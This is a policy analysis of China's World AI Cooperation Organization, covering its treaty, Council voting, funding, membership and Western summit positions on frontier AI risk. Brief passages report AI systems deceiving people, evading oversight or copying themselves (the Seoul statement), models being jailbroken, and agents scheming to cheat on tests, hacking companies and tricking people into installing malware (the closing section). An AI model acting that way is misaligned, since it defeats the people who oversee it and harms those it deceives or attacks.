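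On the matching platform, the least familiar of these, a health ministry might list a need for software that reads chest X-rays, and a company or university in another member state might offer it. That would save small ministries a long search and give Chinese companies, likely the largest suppliers among the members, a new sales channel. The agreement does not require the platform to favour them, and a Brazilian or Malaysian firm could use it the same way.

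WAICO's Council, which includes every member, makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chair at its yearly meeting, taking fair geographical spread into account, so the post need not go to China. The Council may also create working groups and give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. A Western government could therefore attend without joining, if the Council agreed.

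Under Article 10, any state can join with the Council's approval. The agreement sets no entry conditions, so a government does not have to adopt an AI law, report accidents or test its models before it gains access to WAICO's programmes. Any conditions on access would have to come from a later Council decision. A member can leave on a year's notice under Article 17.

### How the Council votes

Article 7 requires the Council to seek consensus. If every effort fails, the Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting". The quorum is two-thirds of all members.

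In an organisation of 29 members, two-thirds is 19.3, so the quorum is 20. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs at least 14 votes if nobody abstains. Magliveras puts the minimum at 13, which would be enough only if somebody abstained, on the usual reading that members who abstain are not "voting". His claim that one vote could decide in an organisation of three members also depends on an abstention.

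| Number of members | Quorum | Votes needed at the quorum, with no abstentions | Votes needed if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The correction does not remove his main worry, which is about the early months. Under Article 15, the agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. If China and Russia are among the three, they could form a quorum on their own and would have the two-thirds majority needed to outvote the third member. The first Council is also likely to write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and states that ratify later would inherit both. Nothing in the voting rule prevents China from using this advantage, though it has reasons not to, since an organisation that set its rules without most of its founders would struggle to attract more members.

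The voting balance changes as membership grows. In a Council of 38 with everyone voting, it would take 13 members to block a proposal, so China could not do so alone. A state that wanted WAICO to take up a neglected subject, such as testing models in African languages, could therefore win a vote without China's support, but it would then have to find the money for the work.

### Who pays

WAICO's regular income will come from annual contributions. Under Article 9, the Council sets them with reference to the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts its members into ten contribution classes, plus another for the least developed. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. This should keep the poorest members' dues low, so those dues will not pay for much. The agreement doesn't fix the size of the budget.

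Other money can come from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and WAICO may earn revenue from joint projects. Magliveras interprets the joint-project provision to mean that WAICO could sell services, even to non-members. Each outside contribution needs the Council's approval and must not distort WAICO's purposes.

That safeguard would stop a donor from using the organisation for something unrelated to AI, but it would do less to limit commercial influence. For example, a Chinese cloud company could offer to pay for a training centre in which every exercise ran on its own models. The Council could accept the offer in good faith, because wider access to AI services is one of WAICO's purposes and matching buyers with suppliers is one of its functions. The trainees would learn useful skills, but afterwards they would find it easier to buy from that company than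 from anyone else.

### What WAICO could do about severe risk

The agreement allows WAICO to work on frontier risk. The fourth purpose in Article 2 is broad enough to include catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and the functions in Article 3 give the Council some practical ways to address them. The Council could set up a working group to write a shared test of whether a model gives novices real help with a pathogen. It could also train testers from member states and encourage governments to accept one another's results, as China proposed in its 2025 action plan.

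The Council would have much less power over a developer that did not want to take part. The functions Magliveras lists do not include inspecting laboratories, licensing models, requiring developers to report accidents or punishing breaches. WAICO's scope excludes military AI, so even voluntary tests would not cover systems built for armies. The United States has not signed, so WAICO standards would apply to American laboratories only if they chose to follow them. The standards would bind Chinese laboratories only if Beijing wrote them into Chinese rules.

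Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN could then hardly ignore them in its Global Dialogue. Binding rules look unlikely, however, because the functions he describes are aligning, co-ordinating, building consensus and sharing good practice, which are the usual tasks of an organisation that works by persuasion. China also has the most advanced developers of any member, so a binding rule on frontier AI would affect it most, and it would have little reason to accept one that its American competitors could disregard.

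WAICO's stated priorities also leave out severe risk. Wang Yi gave Guterres three reasons for creating it, according to the Chinese account in EIN Presswire's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres*: to develop AI that benefits everyone, to help the Global South keep up and avoid a new divide, and to support the UN. SESEC likewise lists capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN as the main areas of work. Neither list includes the treaty's purpose on risk. Members could still add risk to the priorities, because the Council decides what WAICO does.

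### Whether the agreement is in force

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first state to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He spoke of WAICO as still in preparation and promised to push it towards operation, with a focus on practical co-operation and capacity building for the Global South.

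Russia's prime minister then signed a resolution accepting the agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, a news report of 18 November. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so Russia would be the second of the three states that Article 15 requires.

The third is less clear. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, first gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but later gives it as the date of the Russian government's resolution. It does not name a third state. WAICO may therefore have come into legal existence in late November, but that date is not reliable without a notice from China, which keeps the official record of ratifications. Even if it legally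 exists, WAICO still needs a chair, a budget and staff before it can train anyone.

### A new organisation or a roof for existing projects

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Central European think tank on Asia, thinks that WAICO is mostly a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Her argument appears in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), which collects comments from three experts. When she wrote in August 2026, little was known about WAICO's funding or specific plans, and she saw the same vagueness in other recent Chinese initiatives. She expects China to gain a wider set of partners, regular support for its positions at the UN and more openings for Chinese AI products.

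Xi's pledges fit her description. He made them the day after the signing, but China itself promised the training, the centres and the weather system, and the WAICO Council cannot vote to change who receives them. If most of the money stays in such national programmes, WAICO's members will have equal votes over a small part of the total.

However, the WAICO agreement gives recipients some rights that a bilateral project does not. When China trains officials under a bilateral agreement, it can choose the subjects and the teachers, and the partner's main alternative is to decline. WAICO members can propose a programme, vote on the budget and elect the chair. A government could ask for training on how to negotiate with technology suppliers, including Chinese ones. Which description proves right will depend largely on how much money passes through the Council, which the first budgets should show.

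In the same CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues that institutions gain influence by bringing governments together, training their officials and setting technical standards, and that these activities gradually change what counts as good practice. He fears that WAICO will spread a model of AI governance built on state control of information. He gives no example of this from WAICO, which was less than three weeks old, and he calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Still, his argument is a reason to look at what the courses teach as well as how many places they offer, since a course on content filtering and a course on testing for biological misuse would both count as training in AI governance.

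Blablová sees a possible safety benefit in the same process, though China presents the programme mainly as development aid. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or get to ignore their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. She writes that if WAICO led to stricter testing of the models its members use, the effect could reach well beyond the organisation, because Chinese models are spreading quickly.

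### Measuring what recipients gain

Fu's tallies measure attendance, so they show that China can bring officials to Beijing and Shanghai and that a fair number of governments think the trip is worth making. They don't record whether participants later wrote better procurement rules, found faults in hospital software or left for private-sector jobs.

A useful evaluation would track trainees after they return home. After a year, evaluators could check how many still work for their governments and how they have used the training, and compare them with colleagues who applied but did not get a place. Places are likely to be scarce, so ministries will have such colleagues. For the regional centres, the best measure would be how many hours local researchers spend using the machines, since a new centre may be little used. For the matching platform, it would be how many projects are still running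 after the first contract ends, and whether the buyer could change supplier.

Recipient governments have the strongest reason to collect this information, and they do not need China's permission. Members of WAICO could also ask the Council to require such follow-up for every programme it funds.

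## Whether China speaks for developing countries

Xi said in July 2026 that China founded WAICO to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

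A state might speak for developing countries because it is one of them, because it wants what they want, or because they have asked it to. China has good evidence that developing countries want help with AI, but much less that they have chosen it to represent them.

### Whether China is a developing country

China calls itself a developing country, and since states classify themselves at the UN, no UN body can overrule it. The World Trade Organization works in much the same way. In September 2025 China announced that it would stop seeking special treatment as a developing country in new negotiations there, but it kept the status.

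China still has some basis for calling itself a developing country. Average income in China is far below that of the United States, and Chinese officials have recent experience of bringing digital services to poor rural areas. A ministry in Laos or Kenya may find that experience more useful than advice from California.

In AI, however, China is a supplier, second only to the United States in known computing power. Xinhua puts the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion), across more than 6,200 companies. China also describes itself as a donor would. In October 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it a provider of international public goods in AI, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported.

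China, as a supplier of AI, does not always want the same things as the developing countries that are its customers. American chip controls seriously hinder a Chinese laboratory that wants to train a frontier model, but they make less difference to a ministry in a developing country that could not afford the chips anyway.

### What the co-sponsors of resolution 78/311 agreed to

Chinese officials often cite the more than 140 states that co-sponsored resolution 78/311 in July 2024. A co-sponsor adds its name to a draft before the General Assembly adopts it, but doesn't have to spend money or change any law.

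There were too many sponsors for all of them to be developing countries. The Group of 77 has 134 members, including China, so even if every member signed, at least seven sponsors were not members. Some of those may have been Western states, since the United States supported the resolution.

Many sponsors of China's resolution had also sponsored the American one three months earlier, so they were not necessarily choosing China over anyone else. A government that wanted training for its officials had good reason to support both.

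The sponsors also endorsed a milder text than China's own, with no mention of export controls. Their sponsorship therefore shows broad support for capacity building, but not how many of the 140 would have backed a resolution against chip controls. A recorded vote, like those on the right to development, would have given more information about their positions.

### Who has signed the WAICO agreement

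Signing the WAICO treaty is better evidence of support than co-sponsoring a resolution, because members will pay annual dues. TNW reported that no country had formally announced it would join until the ceremony on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed the organisation.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
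| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Supercar Blondie, a website about cars and technology, lists the first 29 signatories in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, but does not specify which of the two Congos signed. The list agrees with Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), which counts 10 African and 12 Asian states and names six others, for a total of 28. The remaining country on the list is Nicaragua.

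Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight later members, which bring the number of named members to 37. EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that one of the eight is the Commonwealth of Dominica, not the Dominican Republic. Guo gave the total as 38 on 9 November without listing the members, so one more state must have signed.

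Zambia, which co-chairs the Group of Friends with China, was among the first 29 signatories. The 37 named signatories are China, 29 members of the Group of 77, and seven countries outside it: Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Serbia and Uzbekistan. A little over a fifth of the Group of 77 has signed, leaving more than 100 members that have not.

India, with more than 1.4 billion people, is the largest developing country missing from the named signatories. The 29 signatories from the Group of 77 have about 1.7 billion people between them. Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and the Philippines are also missing, though one of these absent states could be the unnamed 38th signatory. It is too early to read much into any single absence, because a government may still be studying the agreement, and several signatories joined only two weeks after the first ceremony.

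Some governments had the chance to sign and did not. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That total includes organisations as well as countries, but it is far larger than 29.

Signing also commits a government to little. Most signatories still have to ratify the agreement, and WAICO's stated purposes and functions do not require members to support Chinese positions at the UN.

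In the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Arindrajit Basu (2026) judged that China had yet to win "wholesale buy-in" from the Global South and that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed. He wrote in May, two months before the signing, so the second claim is now out of date. His broader judgement still fits the figures, since nearly four in five members of the Group of 77 remain outside WAICO.

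### Why governments joined

Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership of WAICO reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international co-operation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). It also praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not describe China as speaking for Ethiopia or for Africa, although a Chinese state news agency would have had good reason to include such a remark.

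Sudan's ambassador was warmer, thanking China for creating the first international organisation devoted to co-operation on AI, according to allAfrica's *Le Soudan signe un accord dans le domaine d'intelligence artificielle*. But he was speaking at a signing ceremony in China's foreign ministry, so his thanks may have been partly diplomatic courtesy.

Brazil has practical reasons to join WAICO, the China-led AI body. It has been working with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). But Brazil's government is also promoting an AI bill, PL 2338, that follows the European Union's risk-based approach to regulation. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) calls this a hedge, a way to keep options open with several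 powers. The bill supports that reading, because a country that wanted to adopt China's rules would be unlikely to copy Europe's.

Iran's demands are the closest to China's. At a Beijing summit in November 2026, which Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the first WAICO summit, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. He also criticised "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China used in 2023. Iran is under heavy American sanctions, so these measures affect it far more than they do most developing countries.

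Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics, which they said some members liked. They also called for action against military uses of AI, which are outside WAICO's scope.

The Technology Information Confederation Africa, an industry body, also welcomed WAICO as a chance to build skills and speed up digital transformation, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. The confederation's members could gain from Chinese contracts and training, so its support is good evidence of commercial interest but little evidence of what African governments or the public want.

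### Kazakhstan deals with both sides

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on technology supply chains. It is not in the Group of 77, but it is in the UN's group of landlocked developing countries.

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai for the July conference. On the day of the signing he met executives of Chinese technology companies and discussed AI, farming technology and food security, according to Qazinform's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The next day he said he appreciated China's leadership in setting up WAICO, which he thought could become a leading international institution, Xinhua reported.

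A tally of WAICO members would count Kazakhstan as a supporter of China. But Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica, which is meant to protect AI and chip supply chains from China, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Kazakhstan's government could hardly agree with everything both groups' sponsors want. It more likely sees something to gain from each, such as Chinese technology from WAICO and investment in its minerals from Pax Silica.

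In September 2026 Kazakhstan also joined a declaration on AI safety initiated by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The signatories asked AI companies to accept mandatory testing and independent assessment, according to 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*. They proposed joint reporting of incidents and asked UN members to consider an international institute to set standards and oversee AI.

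So far, none of these commitments has forced Kazakhstan to give up another. That could change if the United States offered advanced chips for a data centre on condition that no Chinese company had access to it, while WAICO wanted to run a regional training programme on the same machines. Kazakhstan would then have to refuse one of them or pay for two sites.

Both powers seem to want firmer loyalties from other countries. In August 2026, reports said that Washington planned to send signatories of its "AI Opportunity Statement" a letter warning them against joining initiatives with requirements that it considered incompatible with its own (Sajid, 2026, *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that countries have the right to choose their own partners and AI models, and that China opposed forcing them to take sides.

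Two days later in Jakarta, Wang Yi asked Indonesia to give WAICO strong support. This was a request rather than a threat, so it doesn't contradict Lin. But Indonesia has a long-standing policy of non-alignment, and both governments are now seeking its attention. Its best response may be to keep accepting offers from both, as Kazakhstan does, as long as neither requires exclusivity.

### What developing countries say for themselves

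The African Union adopted its own Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, the same month as the Chinese resolution. The strategy puts development first and starts from Africa's own priorities, so African governments and China want much the same thing on access. But the strategy also makes reducing the risks of AI one of its main areas of work. Thirteen of the African Union's 55 members are named signatories of WAICO, and they joined individually.

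The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They asked for wider access, capacity building and a central role for the UN. China helped write the statement, so it is not an independent check on Chinese claims. It does show that India can share the main demands without joining WAICO, the Chinese organisation. Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa are in both BRICS and WAICO.

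India has its own ambitions and little reason to let China speak for it. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, whose themes included wider access to AI resources and "safe and trusted AI". Basu writes that the American delegation used the summit to promote the "American AI stack", meaning American chips, models and software. India could talk to Washington about technology and to poorer countries about access at a summit that it ran itself.

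Some developing countries also want more on safety than China has offered. Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and joined the Finnish-led declaration in September. The declaration calls for independent assessment, which China's proposals do not clearly require. The two governments evidently saw no conflict between seeking training from China and asking laboratories to accept outside checks.

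Civil society groups have gone further. The Global South Alliance has called for AI red lines, meaning limits that governments and companies should never cross. Neither the alliance nor China represents the governments of developing countries, but the alliance's call is evidence against the idea that only rich countries care about severe risks. Ressa, the Philippine co-chair of the UN scientific panel, has also campaigned for red lines.

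China is closest to other developing countries on capacity building, which governments ranked first in the UN's consultation. It has less in common with them on export controls and safety. Iran condemns export controls, while Kazakhstan works with the United States on supply chains. On safety, some developing countries want firmer duties for developers than China has proposed.

### What China stands to gain

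Basu argues that China wants other countries' AI rules to resemble its own, with more power for the state and less protection for individual liberties. For years China sought influence mainly by selling equipment through companies such as Huawei. He says it now combines those sales with diplomacy, using training and infrastructure to spread Chinese technology and UN texts to make its approach to governing that technology look legitimate.

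He gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors material on the right to protest even when people use it abroad. He also expects China to use WAICO to settle common positions among its members before they negotiate at the UN. The stronger voice for developing countries that Guo talks about would then benefit China, because many of those countries would repeat what members had agreed in Shanghai.

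Basu infers these motives from China's conduct. He sees self-interest in American policy too, writing that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to reflect its values and benefit Western companies. He also accepts that Chinese technology is often cheaper and easier to install. A clinic benefits from a working diagnostic tool whatever the seller's motives, but those motives matter more when the contract is up for renewal or when the seller's government wants the clinic's country to vote with it at the UN.

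China's record gives some reason to doubt that the strategy will work. Basu notes that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace did not fully persuade developing countries to support a state-controlled internet. Some governments adopted similar methods, including internet shutdowns and content blocking in India and Indonesia, but he attributes this mostly to domestic politics. If a WAICO member censors an AI service, that alone will not prove that the member learned to do so from China.

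China replies that its programme leaves each country free to choose. Guo said in October that China respects countries' digital sovereignty and wants them all to gain the basic capacity to develop AI on their own, Lianhe Zaobao reported. At WAICO's launch, officials stressed that participation did not depend on a country's political system or values, according to The Rio Times.

Joining WAICO does not require a government to adopt Chinese law, which is a fair answer to the charge that China is imposing its system. It is a weaker answer on censorship, because an organisation that sets no conditions on political values will also set none on free expression, which suits governments that want to restrict it.

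Guo's promise of independent capacity is more useful because recipients can check whether China keeps it. A country that learns to run and retrain an open-weight model on its own machines can try to undo the censorship that Basu describes, which it couldn't do if it only rented a Chinese service. China would therefore lose some influence if it kept the promise in full.

China has also sought members outside the developing world. It asked the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a Brussels report that the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo relayed. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States. China may want a universal organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, or it may expect refusals and want credit for asking. *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, reports that no G7 or EU country had joined by October.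 It argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

Guterres welcomed WAICO in Shanghai, but he also said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table". A country with its own seat does not need China to speak for it. WAICO's members can speak for themselves at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Basu expects them to arrive with a common position. If they do, a proposal that Kenya or Zambia drafted and persuaded China to support would be better evidence of representation than a Chinese text with 38 signatories.

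## What Western governments have asked for, offered and signed

Western governments would trade access for safety only if they wanted controls on frontier AI enough to offer something in return. In 2023 and 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union all appeared to want such controls. Their positions have since diverged, and frontier risk no longer appears in the summit texts they sign together.

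### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern and gives frontier developers a special responsibility for testing their systems. It addresses access only by welcoming policies that "could help" developing countries build AI capacity.

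Ministers were more specific in May 2024. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) says a model might pose a severe risk if it gave real help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without approval. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised to promote AI education and recognised a need for joint research with developing countries, but set aside no money for either.

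Twenty-seven countries, including the United States and Britain, signed the Seoul statement, as did the EU. China, Brazil and Ireland had backed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda also signed, so the most detailed summit text on frontier risk is not purely Western. Indonesia and Kenya have since signed the WAICO agreement.

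The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris sets no thresholds and does not mention severe or catastrophic risk. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only specific danger they promised to keep working on was AI's effect on the integrity of information. Capacity building for developing countries appears near the beginning, along with a new platform to support public-interest AI through data, computing power, audits and training. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the summit sidelined discussion of AI risks.

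China and 57 other countries signed the statement in Paris, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance made clear that Washington's priority was to win the AI race and that it saw safety concerns as a hindrance, Basu writes. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

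All three powers, along with Russia and Iran, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and a short passage on secure AI favours voluntary measures led by industry. Most of the rest covers affordable access, skills and adoption, but the endorsers did little more than "take note" of voluntary charters and platforms. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

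| Summit text | Severe risk | Access | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | One clause on capacity building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Weapons, evasion of oversight, a plan for thresholds | Education, joint research, training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | A leading priority, with a new platform | Yes | No | No |
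| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | The main subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States was not alone in removing frontier risk from these texts. France and India hosted the last two summits and had the most influence over the agendas. All 27 EU member states signed in Paris and endorsed the New Delhi text. This shows that they no longer insisted on mentioning catastrophic risk. It does not prove that they had stopped worrying about it, because governments often sign what a host proposes.

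### Safety testing in a smaller group

Smaller groups of countries made more practical agreements on frontier risk. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

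China is in neither group, although it had its own frontier developers. The lists do not show whether it declined or was not invited. Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, is the only one of the ten that belongs to the Group of 77. China's complaint about "exclusive groups" therefore has some basis in safety science as well as in the chip trade.

The leaders in Seoul also supported the creation of more national AI safety institutes and noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made by companies, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Sixteen companies made these commitments, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, whose government stayed out of the arrangement. The companies promised to define the level of severe risk at which they would not develop or release a model.

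The wider group of ministers in Seoul recognised that tests must account for different cultures and languages. Few countries where people speak those languages had an institute that could run the tests, and the ministers did not offer to pay for one.

### Washington's turn to exports

The Trump administration set out its approach in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Basu, the plan's diplomacy is limited to countering "Chinese influence in international governance bodies" and includes no positive agenda for those bodies. An executive order that month created a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In New Delhi, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan promoted this American stack, which starts with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

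Pax Silica gave the export policy partners. Seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). India joined in February 2026. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By the end of the June summit, there were 24 signatories.

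At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries and regions also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment in data centres and models. They want to expand access to computing power and explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. They made no commitment on biological misuse, loss of control or testing by outsiders. China's 2025 AI+ initiative has almost the same gap, so both the United States and China have asked other countries to back AI adoption programmes that don't address frontier risk.

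Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that the future of AI would depend on who builds most, not on "who regulates first", according to Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Two weeks later, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister, to the UN dialogue in Geneva. She spoke about adoption, growth and, in Tanner and colleagues' summary, "liberty-preserving deployment".

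NDTV's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Competition With China* reports that Washington has drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the American partnership, under which countries that also joined China's framework would lose their place. Reuters saw the draft in August. It was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send it.

Ten Pax Silica members, including Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. They called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared task and proposed five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the text. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for all AI since an executive order by President Trump, as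 The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. Researchers usually keep that word for systems far more capable than any human, so its use here does not mean that the ten governments were negotiating about such systems. "Security" in the declaration mostly means keeping technology and supply chains out of hostile hands, though the working group could also take up dangerous model behaviour if its members chose to.

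### Frontier risk as national security

The American government still worries about what frontier models can do, but it now treats this as a national security problem. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing, which leaves open what officials should do with the access. A separate federal centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

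The Commerce Department imposed a much stricter rule on foreign users in the same month, making Anthropic cut off "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had warned it that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about the case, but said the United States saw danger "through the prism" of threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and carefully managed the release of advanced models to prevent their use in attacks on its partners.

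That is a real frontier-risk argument, but partners lost access without having any say in the decision. Participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said that many Pax Silica signatories then wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models. A finance ministry in Nairobi would have had the same worry if it had built its fraud detection on such a model. Whatever its merits, the decision gave Chinese officials a strong example to support their claim that safety can become a reason to shut countries out.

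### The European Union and Britain

For the EU, Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, instead used Geneva to ask for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warn against a race to the bottom. A baseline would give governments a common account of what models can do, so they could debate rules without first arguing about the facts. It would not restrict any developer, and China has promised to support the UN's Scientific Panel, so this is one of the easiest Western requests for China to accept.

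The Commission has gone further. It joined the Finnish-led declaration of September 2026 in favour of mandatory testing. The EU's AI Act also imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In summer 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, but it did not postpone these duties.

The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration less than two weeks before Viola spoke in Geneva. European officials apparently saw no contradiction between securing chip supplies with Washington and asking for more oversight than Washington wants. But if the United States made European access to chips or models conditional on lighter rules, the Commission would have to choose between access and oversight.

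Britain has moved closer to Washington in its diplomacy. It signed the founding text of Pax Silica and the San Francisco declaration, and it endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on frontier risk than the Paris statement Britain had refused to sign. Its technical work has changed less. The government set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to threats such as weapons development and cyberattacks. The institute still tests frontier models, often before their release.

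It also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests. A university in Lagos or Jakarta can use it to examine an open-weight model in a local language. Inspect is therefore one of the few Western contributions that serve both priorities, though the university would still have to find the computing power and staff.

### Who presses for frontier controls now

Pressure for controls on frontier AI now comes more from particular Western governments, parts of governments, scientists and some laboratories than from Western governments as a group. Among governing bodies, Finland and the European Commission are the clearest cases. In the United States, the strongest demands come from the states. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI responded to reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing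 malicious software. They called these events a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

California's law SB 53 sets rules for public reporting of incidents in four risk categories, and California officials have worked with New York on a common definition of an AI incident. Such laws apply directly to the leading American laboratories, unlike summit declarations. But states do not conduct American foreign policy, so Chinese negotiators could not trade concessions for a promise from California.

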